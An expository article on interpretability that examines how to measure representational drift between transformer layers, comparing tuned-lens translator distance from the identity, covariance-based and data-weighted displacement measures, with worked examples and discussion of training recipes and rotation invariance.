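# Measuring representational drift across transformer layers: tuned-lens translator size, covariance similarity and cosine similarity

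## Hidden states, the unembedding and what drift between layers means

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It has a stack of layers, twelve in the smallest GPT-2 model and 96 in GPT-3, each of which produces a vector of numbers, the hidden state, for every token position. The model computes its predictions from the final layer's hidden states. Researchers study the earlier ones to see the computation partway through, and the simplest way to read them is to decode them as if they came from the final layer. This works only to the extent that an earlier layer represents information along the same directions as the final layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) uses the term representational drift for the failure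 of this condition, where the same feature may be represented differently at different layers.

Drift could plausibly be measured in three ways: by training a corrective map for each layer and measuring how far it is from the identity map, by comparing the covariance matrices of the hidden states at two layers, or by taking the cosine between one token's hidden states at the two layers. It is not obvious that any of these measures how far a layer is from the coordinates in which the model forms its output, partly because "drift" can mean several things.

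### From the residual stream to a prediction

Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position alone. A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is everything the layer computes (the notation hides the dependence on other positions). The skip connection carries $h_\ell$ past the layer unchanged. At any depth, the hidden state is therefore the token's original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It is a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large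 ones.

After the last of the $L$ layers come two more steps. A final normalisation rescales the vector, and the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row for each vocabulary item, turns it into scores called logits:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L)$$

The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Each logit is a dot product between the normalised state and one row of $W_U$, so "the coordinates that the unembedding reads" means the directions of those rows. A component of $h_L$ at right angles to all of them affects the logits only through its contribution to the length of $h_L$.

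The normalisation is usually LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. RMSNorm, described in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. With either one, doubling $h_L$ has almost no effect on the prediction, which depends on the vector's direction rather than its length. In the now usual "pre-norm" design, every layer also normalises the copy of its input that goes into $F_\ell$, but leaves the stream itself unnormalised.

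### The logit lens and the translator

Applying the addition rule repeatedly gives the logits in terms of any earlier state:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\Big)$$

Setting the whole sum to zero gives the logit lens, $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 and, according to Belrose and colleagues, found that on GPT-2 the decoded distributions converged roughly monotonically to the model's final answer across layers. This suggested that all layers share one coordinate system. A year later, nostalgebraist found that the method extracted little useful information from the GPT-Neo models, and a variant that kept the last transformer layer helped only partly. The method later worked poorly on BLOOM and the smallest OPT model too.

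The tuned lens of 2023 was the response. It puts a learned affine map, the translator, in front of the logit lens, one for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the bias $b_\ell$ until the decoded prediction matches the model's final one as closely as possible. With $A_\ell = I$ and $b_\ell = 0$, the formula reduces to the logit lens. A more recent readout, the Jacobian lens, replaces the translator with $J_\ell$, the average derivative of the final hidden state with respect to the hidden state at layer $\ell$. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes the logit lens as the special case $J_\ell = I$.

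### Why one might expect a single coordinate system

The argument that all layers share one set of coordinates starts from the skip connection. Elhage and colleagues (2021) point out that whatever a layer writes along some direction stays there until a later layer deletes it. If layer 5 writes a component along the row of $W_U$ for "Paris" and nothing interferes, that component reaches the unembedding unchanged. Leaving the hidden state as it is is also the easiest thing for a layer to learn, since it only requires an output near zero, which the usual penalty on large weights during training also encourages.

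The training objective only scores the model's final predictions. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that each layer may therefore store a concept along whatever direction suits the later computation, and only the last layers have to align with $W_U$. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found that in models with a large $d$, the unembedding occupies a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves most of them free to carry information between layers. They also saw hints that layers clear space in the stream. For example, some feed-forward neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they may cancel what they have just detected.

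A layer can move a feature from one direction to another with a simple update. Let a feature of strength $c$ lie along a unit vector $u$, so that $c = u \cdot h$. A layer that adds $(v-u)(u\cdot h)$ to $h$ removes the feature from $u$, puts it back along $v$, and leaves everything else unchanged. If $W_U$ responds to $v$ but not to $u$, the logit lens detects the feature only after this layer, although the information was already present before it.

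Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained a model in which every read from the stream and every write to it went through its own fixed random rotation. The model performed essentially as well as an ordinary one. So the layers do not need a common basis for their internal work, though the experiment left the stream itself and its skip connections intact. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), working on model compression in *SliceGPT*, had planned to use one rotation to line up the main axes of variation at every depth. They quickly saw that the signals at different blocks "were not aligned", so each block needed its own rotation. This is evidence that the directions of greatest variance change with depth, but it does not show that any particular piece of information changed direction, because new content with a large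 variance would have the same effect.

### Four things that can change between layers

The same ambiguity arises whenever the hidden states at a later layer look different from those at an earlier layer, because at least four things may have happened.

The mean of the hidden states may have shifted. If the layers in between add outputs whose average over ordinary text is not zero, the later states contain a constant offset, so $h' = h + c$, where $c$ is the same vector for every token. Belrose and colleagues argue that the network may come to rely on the average of its remaining updates much like a bias term. If so, the logit lens, which sets those updates to zero, gives the final normalisation a vector unlike any it received in training. Adding one learned constant vector per layer corrects a pure shift.

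The variances may have changed. In the simplest case $h' = Dh$, where $D$ stretches some directions and shrinks others. The normalisation removes a uniform stretch but not an uneven one. If a stream has 768 coordinates, all of size 1, and one of them grows to 100, the root mean square rises from 1 to about 3.7. The normalisation then divides every other coordinate by about 3.7, even though none of them has changed. Transformers do have such outlier dimensions, whose magnitude or variance far exceeds that of the rest, and Belrose and colleagues note that they tend to be spread unevenly over the layers.

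The same information may have moved to other directions, as in the example with $u$ and $v$. If this happens to the whole state at once and preserves lengths, then $h' = Qh$ for some orthogonal matrix $Q$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). No information is lost, since anyone who knows $Q$ can recover $h$ from $h'$.

Finally, a layer may add new information. Attention may bring it in from another token, or the feed-forward block may compute something that no linear map could have extracted from the earlier state $h$. The later state is then $h' = h + n$, where $n$ is the new information. The old information is still encoded in the same way, but the two vectors differ, and no change of coordinates applied to $h$ can produce $n$.

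Shifted means, changed variances and moved directions are all drift in Belrose and colleagues' sense. FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* documentation gives these changes as the reason for training a translator: representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer". New information is easy to mistake for drift, and a measure may well respond to one of these four changes but not to another.

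Real layers do several of these together. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, tried to separate them in 12-layer models of the GPT-2-small class, with about 125 million parameters each, averaging over the five of nine training runs that produced a usable model. He subtracted the mean from the hidden states at each end of a span of layers, found the orthogonal matrix that best maps one set onto the other, and measured how much of the change this rotation accounts for. The rotation's share was 0.33 over layers 1 to 6 and 0.38 over layers 8 to 11, where the model forms its answer. Over layers 8 to 11, 64% of the resulting state was content that the rotation did not supply, and the vectors also grew 1.74 times longer, which a rotation cannot do. To check the method, Oskin inserted a known rotation between two layers, and the fit recovered it completely.

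He interprets these figures as showing that the model adds the answer rather than rotating older content towards the unembedding. This is plausible, but an uneven stretch of old content would also end up in the remainder and count as new. In the same models, the directions that represent concepts also rotate almost as a rigid body, by about 29° per layer. A rotation fitted to the token stream alone predicts their new positions with an $R^2$ of 0.93, against 0.76 for assuming that they stay put. So directions move and new information is added, at least in small models. The experiment doesn't establish the proportions in large ones.

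### Why the identity is a sensible reference

When we measure a translator by its distance from the identity, we assume that the identity is a meaningful reference point. This assumption is open to objection because the residual stream has no built-in axes, so any matrix written in its coordinates might seem to reflect an arbitrary choice.

The objection fails because the choice is the same at every layer. Take any orthogonal matrix $Q$ and rotate the entire stream with it. Rotate the embeddings, replace every matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ that takes input from the stream by $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$, every matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ that adds to the stream by $QW_{\text{out}}$, and the unembedding by $W_UQ^\top$. Each layer now receives $Qh$ and produces $QF(h)$, and the addition goes through unharmed:

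$$Qh + QF(h) = Q\,(h + F(h))$$

A rotation does not change a vector's length, so RMSNorm without its gain commutes with $Q$. At the end of the network, $W_UQ^\top Q\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L)$, so the logits do not change. Ashkboos and colleagues prove this as a theorem. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested it on a trained model whose RMSNorm has a single gain for all coordinates, and found that random rotations changed the loss by far less than a different random seed did.

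The normalisation's separate gain for each coordinate does not commute with a rotation, so *QuaRot* (2024) folds it into the next weight matrix, which leaves the hidden states unchanged. LayerNorm also subtracts the coordinate average, which singles out one direction, the vector of all ones. Ashkboos and colleagues move this subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. This makes the network an RMSNorm network, so the theorem applies.

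Now consider the translator. In the rotated model it receives $Qh$ and has to return $Q(Ah+b)$, so the translator that does the same job is $QAQ^\top$ with bias $Qb$. Its distance from the identity in the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is

$$\lVert QAQ^\top - I\rVert_F = \lVert Q(A-I)Q^\top\rVert_F = \lVert A-I\rVert_F$$

because, as *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) recalls in a related setting, orthogonal factors on either side leave this norm alone. The length of $b$ does not change either. The distance therefore belongs to the model and its translator, and not to the axes in which somebody happened to store the weights.

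Quantities that depend on individual coordinates, such as the diagonal of $A$ and the number of outlier dimensions, do change under rotation. In Elhage, Lasenby and Olah's 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. Randomly rotating the same states spread the extreme values across coordinates, which then looked like draws from a normal distribution. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute the outliers' alignment with the axes to the Adam optimiser, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate.

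The argument also covers only rotations. Under a general invertible change of coordinates $S$, the translator becomes $SAS^{-1}$. If $A$ is the identity, it stays the identity, but a nonzero distance from the identity can grow or shrink depending on $S$. Because the normalisation depends on vector length, a change of coordinates that alters lengths does more than relabel the stream.

The identity map has no special meaning between two separately trained models, since each may have its own $Q$. Oskin used the unembeddings to align two models that differed only in their random seed, and found that their concept directions were about 90° apart, as expected for unrelated directions.

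Within one model, rotating the hidden state at a single layer requires extra computation. If the output of layer $\ell$ and everything after it are rotated, but not what came before, the skip connection still delivers the unrotated $h$. The sum is then $h + QF(h)$, which is not a rotated copy of anything the original model computed. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted a different rotation at each block, so they had to insert an extra $d \times d$ matrix into every skip connection, which adds computation whenever the model runs. An ordinary transformer has no such matrix, so a layer that rotates the residual stream has to produce the difference $(Q-I)h$ as part of its own output. For a rotation of 29° in every plane, that difference is half as long as $h$.

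When the layers do nothing, the architecture gives the identity, so any departure from the identity comes from the layers. Oskin's figure gives a sense of scale. In 768 dimensions, a rigid rotation of 29° is at a Frobenius distance of about 13.9 from the identity, while two unrelated orthogonal matrices are typically about 39 apart.

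## How a translator is trained and how its distance from the identity is measured

A translator starts at the identity, and training determines how far it moves from there, so its size means little unless the training procedure is known. Belrose and colleagues developed the original procedure.

### The training recipe

For a hidden state $h$, the lens computes $\text{TunedLens}(h) = \text{LogitLens}(Ah+b)$, which gives a probability distribution $q$ over the vocabulary. The model, run to its last layer on the same text, gives a distribution $p$. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, averaged over tokens:

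$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and large when the model gives a token a high probability and the lens gives it a low one. If the model assigns 0.9 and 0.1 to two candidate words and the lens assigns 0.5 to each, the divergence is about 0.37, using natural logarithms.

The translator is trained to match the model's own prediction, not the next word in the text. If the model wrongly predicts "London", the translator has to reproduce "London". Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the translator for extracting information from $h$ that the model has not learned to use, a known problem with probes trained on true labels.

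Training changes only $A$ and $b$, which together have about 16.8 million parameters per layer when $d = 4096$. One could instead learn a new unembedding for each layer, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 it would have about twelve times as many parameters. In the tuned-lens experiments, this alternative also took considerably more training steps and larger batches, and often gave worse predictions. The square matrix is also better for measuring drift, because only a map from the residual stream to itself can be compared with the identity.

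The training text comes from the validation set of the model's pretraining data where available, and otherwise from the validation set of the Pile, a large public text collection. Belrose and colleagues join the documents and cut the result into chunks of 2,048 tokens. Training a translator takes 250 steps of $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ tokens (128 chunks) each, or about 65.5 million tokens in total.

The optimiser is stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum. Momentum adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step, and Nesterov's variant computes the new gradient at the point where that sum would move the parameters. The learning rate starts at 1.0 and falls linearly over the 250 steps. The optimiser scales any gradient with a norm above 1 down to a norm of 1. Weight decay of 0.001 pulls the parameters slightly toward zero at every step.

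Training the translators takes little compute by the standards of language models. A public training log with the same loss, number of steps and batch size, levmckinney's *pythia-160m-deduped* (2023), records a run of 3 hours and 39 minutes on a single NVIDIA A10 graphics card. The log for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, levmckinney's *pythia-6.9b-deduped* (2023), records about six hours on two A100 cards. The project's tutorial, *Training and evaluating lenses*, gives the single command that starts such a run with the default settings.

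### Why the code stores the difference from the identity

Weight decay pulls whatever numbers the program stores towards zero. If the program stored $A$ itself, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, decay $\lambda$ and loss gradient $G$ would be

$$A \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,A - \eta\,G$$

Without a gradient, $A$ would shrink towards the zero matrix, which turns every hidden state into the same vector. The released code avoids this. levmckinney's *Reorginize lenses*, a set of changes by co-author Lev McKinney to the project's public collection of lenses, includes the older version of the class that defines a tuned lens. This class sets a weight matrix $W$ and a bias $b$ to zero at the start, and it computes

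$$h' = h + (Wh + b)$$

so that $A = I + W$. The zero start makes the untrained lens identical to the logit lens. A comment in the code says that with this form "weight decay regularizes the transform toward the identity". The same step now shrinks $W$ by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$, which moves $A$ towards $I$.

This choice affects measurements of drift. If a layer's hidden states need no correction, the logit lens already gives the model's final prediction. The loss is then zero at $A = I$ and at $A = cI$ for any positive $c$, because the final normalisation discards the vector's length. If $A$ were stored directly, nothing would oppose the decay. Over 250 steps with the learning rate falling from 1 to 0, and ignoring momentum, $A$ would shrink to about $0.88\,I$. At $d = 4096$, its Frobenius distance from the identity would be about 7.5, even though the layer has no drift. If $W$ is stored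 instead, the distance stays at zero.

The same set of changes includes a script that copies the stored numbers of each old lens into the current version of the class, then checks on random inputs that the two versions give the same log-probabilities to within about 0.0001. The migrated files therefore still hold $W$, not $A$, and the Frobenius distance from the identity is the norm of the stored matrix. Subtracting $I$ a second time would give $\sqrt{d}$, or 64 at $d = 4096$, for a translator that does nothing.

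Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, take this form from the project's code. They used the released lenses to bring hidden states from different layers into more similar coordinates before feeding them to one shared network. To undo the translation afterwards, they computed the matrix $(I+W)^{-1}$ once for each layer of three Pythia models.

*train tuned lens*, a script from outside the project, stores $A$ itself rather than its difference from the identity, and starts it at the identity. It turns off ordinary weight decay and instead adds a penalty of $10^{-4}\,(\lVert A-I\rVert_F^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2)$ to the loss. This also pulls the translator towards the identity, but the optimiser, the amount of text and the strength of the pull all differ from Belrose and colleagues' recipe, so translator sizes from the two programs are not directly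 comparable, even for the same model.

### Candidate measures of size

There are several ways to turn $A$ and $b$ into a single number. The most obvious is the Frobenius norm of the difference from the identity, $\lVert A-I\rVert_F$. It has a concrete meaning. Suppose we feed the translator random vectors $z$ whose coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared distance by which $A$ moves them is $\lVert A-I\rVert_F^2$. The average squared length of these vectors is $d$, so the norm tends to be larger in wider models even if the translator moves every vector by the same fraction of its length. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ corrects for this:

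$$\frac{\lVert A-I\rVert_F}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A value of 0.5 means that the translator typically moves such a random vector by half its length.

The spectral norm measures the largest effect on any single direction, where the Frobenius norm adds up the effects on all of them:

$$\lVert A-I\rVert_2 = \max_{x\neq 0}\frac{\lVert (A-I)x\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

It is never larger than the Frobenius norm. The two are equal when $A-I$ acts on only one direction.

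None of these measures includes the bias, the only part of the translator that can correct a constant offset between layers. The size of the bias is its length $\lVert b\rVert$, in the units of the residual stream, so a bias of length 10 is large for hidden states of length 5 and negligible for hidden states of length 500. Lawson and colleagues found that the average length of the hidden states grows with depth in the models they examined. Biases at different layers can therefore be compared only after dividing each by the typical length of the hidden states at its layer.

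A uniform change of scale raises a different problem. The translator $2I$ is at a distance of $\sqrt{d}$ from the identity, but with no bias it gives exactly the logit lens's predictions. The angle between $A$ and $I$, treated as two long vectors of matrix entries, ignores such a change:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(A)}{\sqrt{d}\,\lVert A\rVert_F}$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}(A)$, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of $A$. Multiplying $A$ by a positive constant leaves the fraction unchanged. If $A$ is a rotation that turns every vector by 29°, then $\theta$ is 29°.

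Five simple maps show how differently these measures behave at $d = 4096$. All have $b = 0$.

| Map $A$ | $\lVert A-I\rVert_F$ | $\lVert A-I\rVert_F/\sqrt{d}$ | Spectral norm of $A-I$ | Angle between $A$ and $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every vector | 64 | 1.00 | 1 | 0° |
| Moves one feature from $u$ to a perpendicular direction $v$ | 1.4 | 0.02 | 1.4 | 1.3° |
| Stretches one coordinate 100-fold | 99 | 1.55 | 99 | 56° |
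| Rotates every vector by 29° | 32 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 29° |
| Random rotation | 90.5 | 1.41 | about 2 | about 90° |

The Frobenius norm is larger for the 100-fold stretch of one coordinate than for a random rotation of the whole space. The angle does not separate rotation from stretching either. The stretch leaves every coordinate axis where it was, yet the angle is 56° because the single large entry dominates the matrix. The spectral norm is nearly the same for a translator that moves one feature and one that scrambles all of them. The Frobenius norm can also be small when one direction has changed completely, and that direction may be the only one that matters for a particular prediction.

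All these matrix measures treat the directions of the residual stream as equally important, although hidden states vary far more along some directions than along others. A data-weighted displacement takes this into account by measuring how far the translator moves the hidden states that actually occur:

$$D = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (A-I)h + b\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

The averages run over the tokens of some sample of text. If the hidden states have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the numerator splits into two parts:

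$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (A-I)h + b\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\big((A-I)\,\Sigma\,(A-I)^\top\big) + \lVert (A-I)\mu + b\rVert^2$$

The first part is the movement that varies from token to token, with each direction weighted by its variance. The second is the constant shift. This shift depends on $A$ as well as $b$, so the length of $b$ alone can be misleading, because a long bias may only cancel $(A-I)\mu$. When $\mu$ and $b$ are zero and all directions have the same variance, $\sqrt{D}$ equals the Frobenius norm divided by $\sqrt{d}$.

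Real hidden states are far from that case. Suppose that in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, centred on zero, one direction has a variance of 10,000 and each of the others has a variance of 1. A translator that deletes only the high-variance direction has a Frobenius distance of 1 from the identity and a $D$ of 0.71. A translator that keeps that direction and randomly rotates the other 4,095 has a Frobenius distance of about 90.5 and a $D$ of 0.58, so it is farther from the identity than the first translator by Frobenius distance but closer by $D$.

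Both rankings are valid because the two measures capture different properties. The Frobenius norm describes the map itself and can be computed from the lens file alone. The displacement describes how much the map changes the hidden states that ordinary text produces, so computing it requires those hidden states, and the result depends on the text chosen. It is also sensitive to uniform scaling, with $D = 1$ for $A = 2I$. A large displacement does not necessarily change the prediction much, because the unembedding may barely respond to the directions in which the hidden states moved most.

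### The distance of a random rotation

A Frobenius distance of 20 or 50 is hard to interpret without a reference. A useful one is the distance that we would find if the two layers had completely unrelated coordinates, so that the map between them were a random rotation. For any orthogonal matrix $Q$, the squared distance from the identity is

$$\lVert Q-I\rVert_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}(Q^\top Q) - 2\operatorname{tr}(Q) + \operatorname{tr}(I) = 2d - 2\operatorname{tr}(Q)$$

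The first and last traces are both $d$, since $Q^\top Q = I$. If $Q$ is uniformly random, each diagonal entry is as likely to be positive as negative, and the trace averages zero. This gives

$$\lVert Q-I\rVert_F \approx \sqrt{2d}$$

A random rotation sends each of the $d$ unit axes to a direction almost perpendicular to its original one, a distance of about $\sqrt{2}$. The squared distances add up to about $2d$, and the reference value is the square root of that sum. For $d = 4096$, it is $\sqrt{8192} \approx 90.5$.

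Individual random rotations hardly deviate from this. The trace of a random rotation has a standard deviation of 1 in any dimension, so the standard deviation of the distance is about $1/\sqrt{2d}$, or 0.011 at $d = 4096$. Almost all rotations of a 4,096-dimensional space are therefore at a distance of between 90.4 and 90.6 from the identity. The map $-I$, which reverses every vector, is farther away, at $2\sqrt{d} = 128$.

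McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested the reference value on independently trained copies of Pythia-70m, a model with 512 dimensions and six layers. For eight pairs of copies, at seven depths each, he used a Procrustes fit to find the orthogonal matrix that best maps one copy's centred hidden states onto the other's for the same text. The average distance of these matrices from the identity was 31.99, compared with a predicted $\sqrt{1024} = 32.00$. The middle 80% of the 56 distances lay between 31.94 and 32.03, close to the spread that the formula predicts.

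A rotation can be at a distance near $\sqrt{2d}$ from the identity without being random. For example, a quarter-turn in every plane has a trace of zero, so its distance is exactly $\sqrt{2d}$. McCann therefore also compared the rotation angles of his fitted matrices with those of random rotations, and found no detectable difference.

For a translator, $\sqrt{2d}$ is only a rough reference value, because $A$ is not usually orthogonal. The matrix in the third row of the table above has a distance of 99 but contains no rotation. A translator's distance can also stay well below 90.5 when the coordinates of two layers are unrelated, because the translator may map only the few directions that affect the prediction and leave the others unchanged.

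### Measured distances

A search found no published layer-by-layer curve of translator size in a standard model by any of these measures. The matrix measures can be computed from trained lens files alone, and FAR and EleutherAI have released these files for GPT-2, Pythia, OPT, Llama-3-8B and other models.

The closest measured example compares two stages of training rather than two layers. McCann used a Procrustes fit to find the rotation between the layer 3 hidden states of one Pythia-70m training run at 3,000 steps and at 143,000 steps. The fitted rotation was at a distance of 16.8 from the identity, against 32.0 for a random rotation. Dividing 16.8 by $\sqrt{d}$ gives 0.74, and the angle between the fitted matrix and the identity is about 44°. Because the matrix does not come from tuned-lens training, the result gives a sense of scale but does not measure drift between layers.

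McCann describes the result as about half the volume of the rotation group that the differences between separately trained copies cover. This confuses distance with volume. Nearly all rotations in 512 dimensions lie within a fraction of a unit of distance 32.0 from the identity, so the share within 16.8 is almost zero. By this reasoning, the coordinates at the two stages are still strongly related.

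Half the distance of a random rotation can still be enough to make a fixed readout fail completely. McCann took a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a small number of active features, and applied one trained on one stage to the other. Its explained variance was −0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. After the fitted rotation, explained variance rose to 0.73, compared with 0.91 on the hidden states the autoencoder was trained on.

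In another of his comparisons, by contrast, the distance was large but had little practical effect. He compared training steps 30,000 and 58,000 of a two-layer transformer with 64 dimensions, trained on sequences of nested brackets. The rotation fitted at the input embedding was 10.4 from the identity, close to the 11.3 expected for a random rotation. Yet the autoencoder transferred well without any rotation, with an explained variance of at least 0.90 at every depth.

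McCann concludes that the drift is concentrated at the input, but most of the distance measured there may come from dimensions that the input vectors do not occupy. These vectors combine nine meaningful tokens with a six-dimensional position code, so they occupy at most 15 of the model's 64 dimensions. The data do not constrain what a Procrustes fit does with the other 49. A random rotation of those 49 alone would give a distance of $\sqrt{98} \approx 9.9$, nearly all of the measured 10.4. The data-weighted displacement would exclude this part of the rotation, because the hidden states have no variance there.

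Training does not change how a tuned-lens translator's matrix $A$ acts on directions that the hidden states $h$ never use. The gradient for $A$ is the average of $g h^\top$ over tokens, where $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the translator's output. If every hidden state is perpendicular to some direction $u$, this gradient maps $u$ to zero, so a translator that starts at the identity still has $Au = u$ at the end of training. Its Frobenius distance from the identity therefore does not include the arbitrary rotation of unused directions that can inflate the distance for a Procrustes fit.

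## Why translator size depends on more than the layer's coordinates

A translator's distance from the identity depends on more than representational drift. Training doesn't always produce the same matrix for the same layer, because translators at very different distances from the identity can make exactly the same predictions. A translator can also lower its loss by predicting what the remaining layers will compute, not only by converting one layer's coordinates into another's.

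### Same predictions, different sizes

Multiplying both $A$ and $b$ by the same positive number does not change any prediction, ignoring the tiny constant that the normalisation adds to avoid dividing by zero. At $d = 4096$, $2I$ therefore makes the same predictions as the identity, even though its distance from the identity is 64. Similarly, for a random rotation $Q$ with no bias, $0.1\,Q$ makes the same predictions as $Q$, but its distance from the identity is 64.3 instead of about 90.5. A translator for a layer with no drift can therefore be as far from the identity as one for a layer whose coordinates are completely unrelated.

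As long as the angle $\theta$ between $A$ and $I$ is below 90°, it gives the smallest distance that any rescaling can reach:

$$\min_{c>0}\lVert cA-I\rVert_F = \sqrt{d}\,\sin\theta$$

The loss does not depend on the translator's scale $c$, so the optimiser determines it. The gradient is always perpendicular to the vector of all entries of $A$ and $b$, because moving along that vector only rescales the translator. By Pythagoras, each plain gradient step therefore makes the vector slightly longer, and bigger steps lengthen it more. Without momentum, the effect would be small in the recipe of Belrose and colleagues, where 250 clipped steps at $d = 4096$ can lengthen the vector by at most about 1%. Momentum makes the steps longer, while weight decay pulls the scale back towards its starting value. Sizes from a single recipe may be fairly comparable in this respect, but two recipes can give different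 sizes for the same layer.

How a constant shift is split between $A$ and $b$ is also partly arbitrary. Suppose the hidden states have the same component, 10, along some direction $u$ at every token, and a mean of zero along all others. Adding $wu^\top$ to $A$ then shifts every output by $10w$, as does adding $10w$ to $b$. If the layer needs only a constant shift of length 10, plain gradient descent from the identity makes about 99% of the correction through the matrix, because the matrix's gradient is ten times the bias's and the input multiplies any change to the matrix by ten again. The bias ends up only about 0.1 long and the matrix about 0.99 from the identity, although the shift is 10. The constant part of the data-weighted displacement $D$, the length of $(A-I)\mu + b$, equals the shift exactly.

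$D$ still depends on scale, but choosing the factor $c$ that makes it smallest removes this dependence. With $h' = Ah+b$ and a positive average of $h\cdot h'$, the result is

$$D_{\min} = 1-\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[h\cdot h']\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert h'\rVert^2}$$

This rescaled displacement is 0 for $2I$ and close to 1 for a random rotation at any scale. The table shows which measures change when the translator changes but its predictions stay the same.

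| Change to the translator | Frobenius distance | Angle between $A$ and $I$ | $D$ | $D_{\min}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply $A$ and $b$ by 2 | Changes | Same | Changes | Same |
| Alter $A$ only on directions the hidden states never use | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |
| Move a constant shift from $b$ into $A$ | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |
| Add the same vector to every row of $A$ (LayerNorm only) | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |

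The last row arises because LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, which cancels anything the translator adds equally to all of them. Subtracting their means from $h$ and $h'$ before computing $D_{\min}$ would correct for this. The problem hardly affects a translator trained from the identity, because its gradient has no such component, but it can affect maps fitted in other ways.

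### What a short run leaves near the identity

Training leaves the translator at the identity along directions in which the hidden states have no component, and changes it only slowly along directions in which they vary little. In a simplified case, suppose the hidden states $h$ have mean zero and training minimises half the average squared distance between $Ah$ and $Mh$, where $A$ is the translator's matrix and $M$ is the correct map. Each gradient step at learning rate $\eta$ then multiplies the remaining error along a principal direction with variance $\sigma^2$ by $1-\eta\sigma^2$.

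If three directions have variances of 100, 1 and 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.01, the first step removes the whole error along the direction with variance 100. After 250 steps, training has removed 92% of the error along the direction with variance 1, but only 2.5% along the direction with variance 0.01. Training for ten times as long would raise that 2.5% to 22%, which would increase the translator's distance from the identity but barely improve its predictions.

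Weight decay limits how much of the correction training makes, even in a very long run. With decay $\lambda$, training in this simplified setting makes only a fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$ of the correction along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$. At the usual $\lambda = 0.001$, that is half the correction for a direction whose variance is 0.001.

The real loss compares probability distributions, so it also depends on how strongly the logits respond to each output direction. Where they hardly respond, training does little to correct the translator's errors. Distances can therefore be small because the coordinates agree, because they disagree in directions where the hidden states vary little or the unembedding hardly responds, or because the training run was short. $D$ gives little weight to low-variance directions, so it depends less on the length of training.

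### Computation that looks like a change of coordinates

Even when there is no drift, a perfectly trained translator with its scale fixed may differ from the identity. Suppose a unit vector $u$ encodes "the country is France", and the unembedding's row for "France" lies along $u$. The row for "Paris" lies along a perpendicular unit vector $p$. The later layers retrieve the capital by taking the component along $u$ and adding three times that amount along $p$.

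$$h_L = h + 3p\,(u\cdot h) = (I+B)\,h,\qquad B = 3pu^\top$$

For $h = 2u$, the logit lens predicts "France". The final state is $2u+6p$, so the model predicts "Paris". A translator with $A = I+B$ and no bias reproduces the model's prediction for every hidden state, and its loss is zero. The identity has a higher loss, so training moves the translator away from it, to a Frobenius distance of 3 if its output keeps the scale of the final state. But the two layers use the same coordinates, since the France feature is still along $u$ at the end and "Paris" has the same direction throughout.

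By comparison, a layer that actually moves a feature from $u$ to $p$ adds $(p-u)(u\cdot h)$, so the best translator is at a distance of 1.4. Moving the feature differs from computing from it only in the strength of the new component and in whether the layer deletes the old one. Restricting $A$ to rotations does not cleanly separate the two cases either. A rotation of 71.6° in the plane of $u$ and $p$ sends $2u$ to the same direction as $2u+6p$, so it also predicts "Paris". Its predictions are wrong only for other hidden states, such as one that already has a component along $p$.

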